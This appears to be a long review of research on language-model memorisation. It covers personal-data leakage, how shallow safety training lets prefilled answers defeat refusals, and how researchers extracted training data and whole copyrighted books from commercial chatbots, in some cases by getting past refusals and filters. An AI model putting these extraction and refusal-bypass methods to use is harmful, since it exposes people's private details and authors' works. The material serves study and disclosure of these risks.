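Other evidence suggests that membership tests add little once a model has generated the candidates. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) generated 20 possible endings for each of 1,000 training passages with GPT-Neo 1.3B, then used various membership tests to pick the true ending. The best tests were only slightly better than choosing the most probable ending, and some were worse. Chen and Shokri apply their score during generation, where it can change which candidates appear, but their low recovery rates do not suggest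 a large advantage.

### Telling a leaked detail from an invented one

A model may give a telephone number after a lead-in that uses "correct answer" framing, whether or not it has memorised one. Testers can estimate how many correct numbers are guesses by asking the same question about invented people.

In this invented example, a model's training data included a lamp company's staff directory. A tester makes up 200 people and assigns each an email address in the company's usual format and a random four-digit telephone extension, to check the model's answers against. The tester then asks the model for the email address and extension of each of 200 employees, and then of each made-up person.

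| Model's answer | Employees in the directory (200) | Invented people (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an email address | 196 | 194 |
| Gives the address on file | 150 | 144 |
| Gives an extension | 181 | 178 |
| Gives the extension on file | 31 | 0 |

The model answers almost as often for invented people as for employees, so an answer alone is not evidence of a leak. The 150 correct email addresses aren't evidence either, because the model got 144 right for the invented people by following the pattern, and a difference of three percentage points could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The 31 correct extensions are strong evidence. There were no matches among the 200 invented people, so the true rate of lucky guesses is unlikely to be above 1.5 per cent, and the rate for employees was 15.5 per cent.

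The invented names should be as common as the employees' names and come from the same languages, because a model may guess better for some names than others. If extensions follow a rule, such as one range for each department, the tester should apply the same rule to the invented people. The comparison estimates only the overall rate of leakage, so it can't distinguish a memorised email address from a correct guess for any one employee.

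Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this one in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, comparing details from a model's training data with details of real people outside it. They studied three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of telephone numbers when given the 100 tokens before each one.

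They then measured how much of each detail was already in the prompt, starting from this formula:

overlap = longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the detail ÷ length of the detail

The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses that the model completed and 0.50 for the others. The model completed almost no addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Many of the correct telephone numbers came after a fax number or another extension that differed by one or two digits. When the researchers gave the model a person's name instead of the original text, about 80 per cent of the correct email addresses were Gmail addresses, and most of them resembled the person's name.

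Discarding every case with high overlap would be too strict, because a model can memorise an address that contains its owner's name. But Luo and colleagues also found that, at the same level of overlap, the models gave very similar probabilities to details from the training data and to unseen ones. The models could sometimes complete an unseen person's details too. Guessing therefore seems to explain most of these models' apparent leaks.

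### Leakage from real models

Early studies showed that language models could leak real personal data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues recovered credit card numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron. According to Luo and colleagues, a 2022 study by Huang and colleagues found that models could reproduce personal details when prompted with their original context but were weaker at linking them to a name. In 2023, Lukas and colleagues found that leakage increased with repetition and model size.

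If a prompt names nobody, the model can't guess an address from a name in the prompt. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving GPT-J 6B, an open model whose training data included the Enron emails, a blank email header 5,000 times. The replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from that collection per run. Some matches may still be guesses, because company addresses often follow a pattern that a model can combine with common names. Luo and colleagues asked their 13-billion-parameter model for lists of email addresses and found only 140 real ones in 640,000 responses. One possible reason for the difference is that the blank header resembles the start of an Enron email. Addresses may also recur more often in that collection than on ordinary web pages.

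*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) reports much higher rates when the attacker has the text just before the detail. Maricato took 500 documents from the training portion of the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number, and sampled 32 continuations from several Pythia models. With that many attempts, a detail with a probability of 2.1 per cent has an even chance of appearing at least once. A detail counted as leaked if the model reproduced it exactly and did not produce it after the opening of a different document.

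| Model or type of detail | Details counted as leaked |
|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 5.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 8.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 16.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B, email addresses only | 21.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B, telephone numbers only | 9.5% |

The comparison with a different document rules out details that the model produces almost anywhere, such as a widely used support address. It does not rule out details guessed from a person's name, because the other document's opening would not normally contain that name. Luo and colleagues' results show that a model can reproduce an unseen person's details when the prompt contains strong clues, although Maricato argues that this cannot happen by chance. Maricato did not run the identifier test on unseen documents, so the 16.6 per cent may include an unknown number of guesses.

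The risk also varied by type of text. Pythia 6.9B leaked 35.8 per cent of the details in code, markup and configuration files, compared with 12.1 per cent in prose. In a separate test, which unlike the first included unseen documents, Pythia 2.8B recovered much more of the text in seen code than in unseen code, but the difference for prose was close to zero. The prose figure is therefore harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised contact details that recur across many pages without memorising the surrounding text, or it may have guessed them.

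In these 2026 studies, researchers used older, openly released models because they needed access to the training data to check whether each detail was in it. The results give no reliable estimate for current commercial chatbots, whose developers rarely publish their training data.

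## What safety training changes and what it leaves in place

Most measurements so far come from base models, or from models prompted like base models. But most people use chatbots, which have had safety training and often decline to recite a book or give out somebody's telephone number. A refusal could mean that this training erased the memorised text, or only that it changed how the model begins its reply. Research on dangerous requests, such as for help with a crime, supports the second explanation, although it didn't test memorised text.

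### Comparing a model before and after safety training

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared the base and safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer generated by a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. They then ran each pair through both versions of each model and compared the next-token probabilities at every position in the answer.

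Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up the following over every token in the vocabulary:

P(safety-trained) × log₂(P(safety-trained) ÷ P(base))

The divergence is zero if the two versions give identical probabilities, and large if the safety-trained version assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base version. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of a reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If safety training raises the probability of the refusing token from 0.02 to 0.98, the divergence is about 5.4 bits. Thirty tokens later, if training has only moved a probability from 0.70 to 0.72, the divergence is about 0.001 bits.

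For both models, the divergence between the safety-trained and base versions was much higher over the first few tokens of the harmful answers than later on. After those tokens, the two versions made similar predictions. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

A shallow change can still make a model refuse very reliably. By the chain rule:

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest of answer | request, first token)

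If training brings the first factor close to zero, the whole answer becomes extremely improbable, even if the second factor hasn't changed at all.

Qi and colleagues also showed that the opening words of a reply can sharply reduce harmful output even without safety training. GPT-4 rated 68.6 per cent of the Llama base model's replies to the harmful requests as harmful, and 85.4 per cent of the Gemma base model's. When the researchers started the replies with one of five stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", the share fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent for Llama and between 1.0 and 14.1 per cent for Gemma. A base model's training data contains many refusals, and the model rarely follows the start of one with the help that was requested. The safety-trained versions depend heavily on such phrases. Llama began 96.1 per cent of its replies with one of two of them, and Gemma began 96.7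 per cent with a single one.

This second experiment shows that changing the opening would be enough to make a model refuse. The evidence that training does little more than that comes from the divergence measurements. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, but not whether the difference makes the model safer. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

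Since the model continues from whatever its reply already contains, a prefilled answer can displace a refusal.

### Why the opening changes most

Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write example replies don't normally start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through, so the examples don't train the model to do this. In reinforcement learning, the model's own replies are scored. Once nearly all of those replies begin with a refusal, the model almost never produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so the scoring rarely penalises what would come after it.

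*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how strongly training affects each token. When a model trains on a token to which it gives probability *p*, the push to raise that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. The push would be 0.98 for the first word of a refusal if its probability were 0.02, and 0.05 for a later word with a probability of 0.95. Lyu and colleagues measured token probabilities in two Llama base models on 256 refusals, and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens. The base model can already continue a refusal, so the training mostly teaches it to start one.

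Their proof assumes that the later probabilities are close to 1, but the measured averages were nearer 0.5. The researchers consider this high for ordinary prose because a refusal can continue in many equally good ways. At 0.5, a single example still gives a fairly strong push. But examples with different wordings push in different directions, and may largely cancel out if the base model already has roughly the right mix of wordings. The proof therefore doesn't cover real refusals, though the explanation is plausible.

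### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might comply with a harmful request because it failed to detect the harm, or because it detected the harm and complied anyway. In open models, researchers can investigate which happened by examining the hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each token to predict the next one.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states in three open chat models, focusing particularly on harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last chat-format marker before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Omitting the markers that normally follow the request reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96.0 to 58.9 per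 cent in Llama 3 8B, and from 100 to 85.3 per cent and from 98.0 to 81.3 per cent in the other two models.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied what happens inside a model when a prefilled answer stops it from refusing. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small chat model, which normally refused all 100 harmful requests but refused only 3 with a prefilled answer. Kwon trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the hidden state at the end of a request, whether the request was harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmful requests that the model complied with averaged 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Three other models, with up to 3.8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

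Part of this result is automatic, because a model computes the hidden states for the request before it processes any of the reply, so nothing in the reply can alter them. The model's compliance is the informative part, because it had represented the requests as clearly harmful. When Kwon used a weaker prefilled answer, however, the model refused 41 of 70 requests, and tended to refuse those with a stronger harm signal.

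To find out where the refusal fails, Kwon put the harm signal back into the hidden states at different positions in the reply and counted how often the model refused.

| Where Kwon restored the harm signal | Replies that became refusals |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| A single token at the start of the reply | 9% |

The window consists of the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens. Its first half ends about seven tokens after the prefilled words, so the "first half" in the paper's title refers to only the opening phrase or so of a reply that might run to several hundred tokens. The result agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that the opening is decisive, though it suggests that a short stretch of tokens matters, not just the first one.

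Some of the recovered refusals have nothing to do with harm. In a run with similar settings, random signals of the same strength as the harm signal restored 14 per cent of refusals on average, compared with 48 per cent for the harm signal. Kwon got a cleaner result by recording how the hidden states differ between refusing and complying, then adding that difference to the early part of the reply. The model refused 74 per cent of a separate set of requests with this signal and none with a random one.

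### The control on a base model

These experiments show where a refusal fails, but the failure has two possible explanations. The prefilled words might disable something that safety training built, or the model might just be continuing the text, as any language model would. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. To test the two explanations, Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefilled words. A control run blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

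When Kwon blocked the prefilled words in the safety-trained Qwen model, refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the control run. Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version, which has no safety training to disable. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64 to 25 per cent, and stayed at 64 per cent in the control run. In a base model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 68 to 30 per cent, and was 66 per cent in the control run.

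The base models also depend on the opening words, so ordinary continuation is probably the main reason the safety-trained model keeps going. But safety training does have some effect, since with the prefilled words blocked, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

The evidence is limited because it comes from a single independent researcher, and the full set of experiments covers only two small models. With attention blocked, most of the safety-trained model's replies were still not refusals, so other pathways must also carry the effect. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, refusals did not clearly return. The largest commercial models, which may have had much heavier safety training, have not been tested.

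### How the chat format hides memorised text

The most direct evidence on memorised text comes from Satvaty and colleagues' study of web passages with and without a retrieved document. The Llama, OLMo and Falcon models in that study were the instruction-trained versions. When they were tested without the chat format, hundreds of passages still met the study's threshold for extraction. Later training had therefore not erased those passages, but the study did not include the base versions, so it can't show whether training had weakened the memorisation.

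Satvaty and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the prefix was the user's message and the suffix was the assistant's reply. Measured memorisation fell substantially for all three models at every prefix length, though the paper shows the drop only in graphs, without exact numbers. The researchers explain that this test scores a different continuation. In the training data, the suffix came directly after the prefix. The chat format puts a marker between them to open the assistant's turn, and the passage never appeared in training with that marker in the middle.

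The invented sentence about the lamplighter shows how this can affect a score. The first column lists probabilities from the model that had memorised the sentence. The other two columns show different ways the chat format could have lowered the total.

| Next token | Plain text | Chat format, only the first token affected | Chat format, every token affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.093 |
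| brass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.098 |
| keys | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.102 |
| Product | 0.84 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

A memorised sentence can become about 900 times less likely for either of two reasons. The model may only have become unlikely to start its reply in the middle of a sentence, in which case it would still finish the passage almost as reliably as before once it had started. Alternatively, the chat format may make the whole passage harder to reproduce. Satvaty and colleagues report probabilities for whole suffixes, which cannot distinguish between these explanations. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can distinguish between them by reporting the probability of each token.

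Refusals probably explain little of the drop. The test passages were ordinary web text, such as business listings and government announcements, which an assistant has no obvious reason to withhold. A chatbot that receives half a business listing is more likely to comment on it or ask what the user wants. A low score in the chat format is therefore not evidence that safety training has taught the model to protect the text. It also doesn't show that the text is gone from the model, since the same weights give the passage a much higher probability without that format.

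A chatbot's operator normally imposes the chat format on every message, so the lower figure is closer to what its users could extract with a plain opening. The higher figure applies when someone downloads an open-weight model and leaves the format out.

### Text that the chat format brings out

The chat format is itself a lead-in. Its markers appear in the examples used in later training but not in web pages, so they make most web text less likely to follow. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, reasoned that the format should therefore bring out those training examples. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn, and the model wrote a user's message, often with an answer.

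The researchers compared each output with the closest example in the published data from the model's later training. They used an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Across 1,000 outputs, the average similarity to the closest example was 0.892 out of a maximum of 1. When the prompt was only the marker that begins any document, the average was slightly lower, as expected, at 0.857.

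In one of the more striking matches, the model generated a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same numbers and correct answer as a training example, but different wrong options. The two questions had an embedding similarity of 0.986 but an edit-based similarity of 0.699, well below the 0.9 threshold Google used for approximate memorisation in Gemini 2.5. Barbero and colleagues estimate that edit-based matching misses at least 90% of the extractable data.

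That estimate depends on what counts as extraction. Similarity of meaning was enough for the researchers because they were concerned with the commercial value of training data, and a maths question with different wrong options is just as useful for training. It isn't enough for a copyrighted passage or a password. Exam-style questions also resemble one another, so some outputs might score above the researchers' threshold of 0.95 against a collection that the model had never seen, and a comparison with matched controls would show how many.

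The researchers trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 filtered outputs from the extraction. It performed about as well on most of the eight benchmarks as a model trained on the original examples. The main exception was a test of following instructions, where it scored 0.50 compared with the other model's 0.66.

Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained to solve problems through reinforcement learning, and found that it reproduced some of its training questions word for word. They had not expected this, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to predict the questions. The probability of some questions had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during reinforcement learning. Part of the increase may reflect a general shift towards maths questions, which could be tested by checking whether similar questions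 the model had not seen also became more probable.

The method requires control over the chat format, so it does not apply directly to closed models. It shows that a model can memorise text from later training, even as that training teaches it to refuse. A developer who includes customer conversations in the later-training data should therefore test for them separately, using the chat format, because a test that uses only plain web text could miss them.

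### Hidden text and removed text

A memorised text is hidden from one kind of prompt if the model rarely produces it when prompted that way, but another kind of prompt gives it a probability well above that of matched controls. It has been removed if no prompt raises its probability above that of the controls. Satvaty and colleagues' results fit the definition of hidden text, at least for passages that the models could not have predicted without memorising them.

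If even one test recovers a text, safety training has hidden the text rather than removed it. Failed tests cannot prove removal, but they make it more credible as testers try a wider range of prompts and formats. Testers can also look for hidden text by briefly training the model further, but those results need separate controls.

The distinction concerns only the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, not how the model stores it. Testers can therefore apply the distinction without settling whether a model "contains" its training data bit for bit, a question on which Barbero and colleagues expressly take no position.

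### Do refusals to recite work the same way?

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Kwon measured memorised text, so it is an inference that refusals to recite are shallow too. There is reason to doubt this inference, because a model has to detect harm in a request before it can refuse it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signal for harmfulness varies between categories of risk, while the signals for refusal are more alike. A model may therefore refuse to recite a novel in much the same way that it refuses to help with a burglary, but it would need to detect something quite different in the request. A prompt that consists only of the novel's first paragraph may not contain a request at all.

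Small changes in token probabilities can also prevent exact copying while barely reducing harmful advice, because a verbatim copy needs one particular sequence, whereas a model can word the same dangerous instructions in thousands of ways. Suppose that safety training lowers the probability of each token in a memorised passage from 0.99 to 0.90. If all the other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is only about 0.2 bits at each position, compared with 5.4 bits in the earlier example. Yet the chance of sampling 50 tokens correctly falls from about 60 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Training that looks shallow by Qi and colleagues' measure could therefore prevent most verbatim copying by a chatbot that samples its replies, but it would not prevent copying under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

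However, Kwon's base-model control indicates that most of the effect is ordinary continuation, and memorised passages are especially easy to continue. If safety training barely changes how a model predicts the later part of a harmful answer, it seems even less likely to change how the model predicts the later part of a novel, since few safety training examples would contain that text.

The claim that refusals to recite are shallow is reasonable but untested. Researchers could test it fairly simply by taking a model whose base and safety-trained versions are both public, scoring the same memorised passages and matched controls in each version, with and without the chat format, and reporting the probability of each token.

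### Refusals can go deeper

Another interpretation is that shallow refusals reflect how developers have trained models so far, rather than a limit on what training can do. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) takes this view, attributing shallow refusals to a training signal that weakens at later positions and leaves the model's learning incomplete.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 when the training followed a different order, so even the standard method had some effect well beyond the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that training a model to assess a request before replying spreads the change over the whole assessment. Qi and colleagues also obtained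 deeper refusals with additional training examples.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal that a reply is harmful grows clearer as the reply gets longer, though the signal is easy to detect only at chat-format markers inserted into the reply. A model with such a signal could learn to use it to refuse at any point in a reply. It is not known whether models have a comparable signal when they reproduce memorised text.

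The rival reading weakens any general claim that safety training is superficial, but it doesn't show that deeper training would erase memorised text. A model that can stop reciting a passage after 50 words may still have the rest in its weights, and might produce it in a format that the training did not cover. If training lowered the passage's probability to that of matched controls in every format and at every position, the passage would count as removed, whatever method the developer used.

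## Testing a deployed chatbot

Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot can usually only send messages and read the replies, in the chat application or through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). They rarely know what the training data contained.

### Working from replies alone

A tester who cannot see the model's probabilities has to ask for a passage repeatedly and count how often it appears. If it never appears in *n* independent attempts, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is about 3 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. Both limits are high for a product whose users together make millions of attempts. A test of 100 attempts has only about a one in ten chance of producing a passage with a probability of 0.1 per cent.

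The tester also has little control over decoding. Many APIs let users set the temperature, but they don't usually offer beam search. A temperature of zero should make replies repeatable, but they can still vary. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and then complied with an identical one after a delay.

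A reply with no copied text in it can have several causes:

- The chatbot may treat the opening as a question. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to continue a sentence about the number of staff at the BBC. It replied that the information was incomplete, although the researchers later showed that it had memorised the text.
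- A filter may block the output. In Ahmed and colleagues' early runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to documentation about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted material.
- The chatbot may refuse partway through. Grok 3 reproduced text from *1984* until the 24th request to continue, when it refused and offered a continuation of its own.
- The chatbot may write something new. GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and events but in different words.

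Only the last of these suggests that the model may not have memorised the passage, and even then a different prompt might elicit it. A tester should count each kind of reply separately, because a single failure rate would combine cases where the model had not memorised the passage with cases where a filter blocked it.

A company can also change its system during a test by replacing the model, editing the hidden instructions or adding a filter. Ahmed and colleagues limited their experiments to about a month for this reason. Two of their four systems had version names that included a date, which makes it easier to identify the tested model later, but the software around a dated model can still change. Testers should therefore record the date, version, settings and full replies, and run their controls in the same period. Failing to repeat a result months later doesn't refute it, because the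 company may have fixed the problem.

Results from an API may not apply to the chat application. In an early trial, Ahmed and colleagues obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from ChatGPT's web application but could not reliably do so through the API.

### A chatbot that seemed to have memorised almost nothing

Nasr and colleagues carried out the first large extraction of training data from a safety-trained commercial chatbot. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model used in ChatGPT at the time, and it seemed unusually safe at first. When they prompted it with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, 0.02 per cent of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to a copied sequence of at least 50 tokens. The rate was 0.85 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

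A different kind of prompt, which no longer works, made GPT-3.5 Turbo output training data about 150 times as often. For $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct examples. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports a total of 27,171. The longest example was over 4,000 characters of a website's terms of service. The same approach worked far less well on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, recovering text from 23 training documents for $113.

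OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers compared the chatbot's output with public training text instead. They combined four collections into a 9-terabyte dataset and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after checking how much the dataset overlapped with news articles written after the largest collections were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

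This check misses a lot of copied text. Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, but only 70 of the 494 were in their collection.

They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9 per cent contained details that were also in the collection. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than the long copies, because short details are more likely to match by chance.

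The researchers used the extracted text to test the standard prefix method on passages they knew the chatbot could reproduce. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest examples and asked for the rest.

| Model | Exact match | Exact or nearly exact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (chat) | 3.5% | about 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 75% | 84% |

The standard test therefore missed more than 90 per cent of the memorised passages in the chat model, even with a long exact prefix. Some of the passages may have been boilerplate that a model could continue without having memorised it, and the researchers didn't test unseen text for comparison. But predictable text should have been easy for both models to continue, so it can't explain the gap between them.

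Most of these passages were hidden rather than removed, by the earlier definition. The researchers think the chat model's safety training probably hid them, but the experiment can't separate the training's effect from that of the chat format, which also makes a plain continuation less likely.

A tester can use repeated outputs to judge how much text remains to be found. If most extracted passages have appeared only once, further queries will probably produce new ones, whereas many repeats suggest that few remain. More than 93 per cent of the passages from ChatGPT had appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimator, which is based on this idea, gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues thought the true number was more likely in the hundreds of millions, but that assumes ChatGPT would follow the same curve as GPT-Neo 6B, an open model that had been sampled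 much more thoroughly.

### Asking for a whole book

Nasr and colleagues mostly looked for any training text they could find, but an author or publisher needs to know whether a chatbot will reproduce one particular work. Ahmed and colleagues tested this between mid-August and mid-September 2025 with thirteen books and four systems: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so we can infer little about ordinary books from the results.

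The test had two stages. In the first, the researchers gave the chatbot a short opening, usually part of the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. The attempt passed if one unbroken run of words in the reply covered at least 60 per cent of the text that should have come next. Gemini and Grok complied directly. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, but the researchers overcame the refusals.

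In the second stage, they repeatedly asked the chatbot to continue, without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the chatbot refused, announced the end of the book or returned a server error, or when they reached a limit on the number of requests. They then joined the replies and compared them with the original.

Each new request used the chatbot's previous output as its lead-in. An accurate copy made the chatbot more likely to reproduce the next part of the book, but an early mistake could cause the rest of the run to diverge from the text. A low score can therefore result from an early mistake, and the model may still have memorised later chapters that the test never reached.

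### Near-verbatim recall

The usual comparison of 50 tokens doesn't work for a reply as long as a novel. Exact matching would be too strict, while counting every shared phrase would include many coincidences. Ahmed and colleagues instead measure near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appears in the output in long, almost exact passages:

1. Remove trivial differences, such as capital letters and styles of quotation mark, and split both texts into words.
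2. Find the longest run of words that the two texts share. Repeat the search in the text before it and the text after it, until no shared words remain. The result is a list of exact blocks in the same order in both texts.
3. Merge neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is at most two words in each text and the two gaps differ in length by no more than one word.
4. Drop every block with fewer than 20 matching words.
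5. Merge again, now allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ in length by no more than three.
6. Drop every block with fewer than 100 matching words.
7. Add up the matching words in the remaining blocks and divide by the number of words in the book.

Suppose a chatbot's attempt to reproduce a 1,000-word story contains verbatim blocks of 60 and 45 words, separated by one changed word, and a 12-word block much later. The first merge joins the two long blocks into one with 105 matching words, since the changed word doesn't count. The 12-word block has no close neighbour and is too short to keep. The merged block passes the 100-word minimum, so recall is 105 ÷ 1,000, or 10.5 per cent. If the second block had been 39 words long, the merged block would have had only 99 matching words and recall would have been zero.

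The 100-word minimum is strict because the researchers could not check the training data. It is about 130 to 140 tokens, well over twice the usual minimum of 50.

The score can understate extensive copying. It misses copies broken up by frequent small changes and may miss passages in the wrong order. A 90-word poem would score zero even if the chatbot reproduced it perfectly. Testers would need a lower minimum length for short works, with controls to show how often unseen text reached it.

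### What the four systems reproduced

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
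| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

An appendix to the paper lists slightly lower recall for this book, at 92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 per cent in the same order, but the differences don't affect the main finding. The opening contained almost none of the text that followed, so the prompt could not have supplied blocks of several thousand words.

The next table gives recall for the other books that reached the second stage.

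| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | – |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
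| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | – |

A dash means the researchers report no second-stage result. Across both tables, recall was 10 per cent or less in 34 of 45 runs. The thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, failed the first stage on all four systems.

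A small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced is about 3,700 words.

Runs can also have low recall for different reasons. Gemini's run on *The Hobbit* ended early, after about 5,700 words, but 86 per cent of those words counted as copied. Grok produced about 251,000 words for *A Game of Thrones*, of which only 1.5 per cent counted. The rest could include repeated or misplaced passages as well as new writing. Testers should therefore report output length as well as recall.

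GPT-4.1's low scores partly reflect refusals. In the main runs it always refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text in a more intensive test, where they restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1's score of 4.0 per cent for *Harry Potter* therefore understates how much it had memorised. The second test supplied more of the original text, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

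As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four systems. It failed the first stage every time, as expected, so the researchers never calculated near-verbatim recall for an unseen book.

Writing at length about a book's characters and events is evidently not enough to produce a high score by accident. In failed runs, Grok wrote more than 26,000 words in response to the opening of *Beloved*, and Gemini wrote nearly 17,000 for *The Da Vinci Code*, but neither output contained a block that passed the 100-word minimum.

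### Why the scores do not rank the systems

Ahmed and colleagues warn against concluding from these tables that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorised the most and GPT-4.1 the least, because they did not test the systems under equal conditions. They chose different settings for each system to get as much text as possible, and they overcame refusals on two systems with a technique they didn't try on the others. Each score comes from a single run, and some of Grok's runs ended early because of server errors.

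The researchers tested Gemini with nine combinations of two settings that discourage repetition, and its recall of the first *Harry Potter* book varied considerably. They used the best combination for that book in all of Gemini's main runs, although other combinations worked better for some of the other books. The 76.8 per cent for *Harry Potter* is therefore the best of several attempts, and some of Gemini's other scores could have been higher with other settings.

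The quoted costs have a similar problem. Gemini's reported *Harry Potter* run cost $2.44, but all the second-stage runs for that book together cost $171.26. Someone who already knew the best settings would pay the lower price, while someone starting from scratch might pay much more.

Costs also differed between systems because prices and conversation lengths varied. Each request includes the text so far, so Claude's *Harry Potter* run used about 29 million input tokens to produce 118,000 tokens of output. Eight of Claude's twelve runs cost more than $100. The most expensive run, for *Beloved*, cost $189.20 and recovered only 2 per cent of the book.

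A fair ranking would need the same books and number of attempts for each system, several runs per book, and settings chosen using books that are not scored. Even then, it would measure only how readily each system reproduces books under that procedure. A model may have memorised much more than its system reproduces, because a strong output filter could hide the rest. The published results do show that all four models had memorised long passages and that their safeguards did not reliably prevent copying.

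Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before making the results public. All except xAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Newer models and developers' own figures

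All four companies have since released newer models. No paper seems to have repeated this kind of test on a chatbot released in 2026, so the published scores are a poor guide to current products. A newer model may have memorised more text, since larger models generally do, but better filters may let less of it through.

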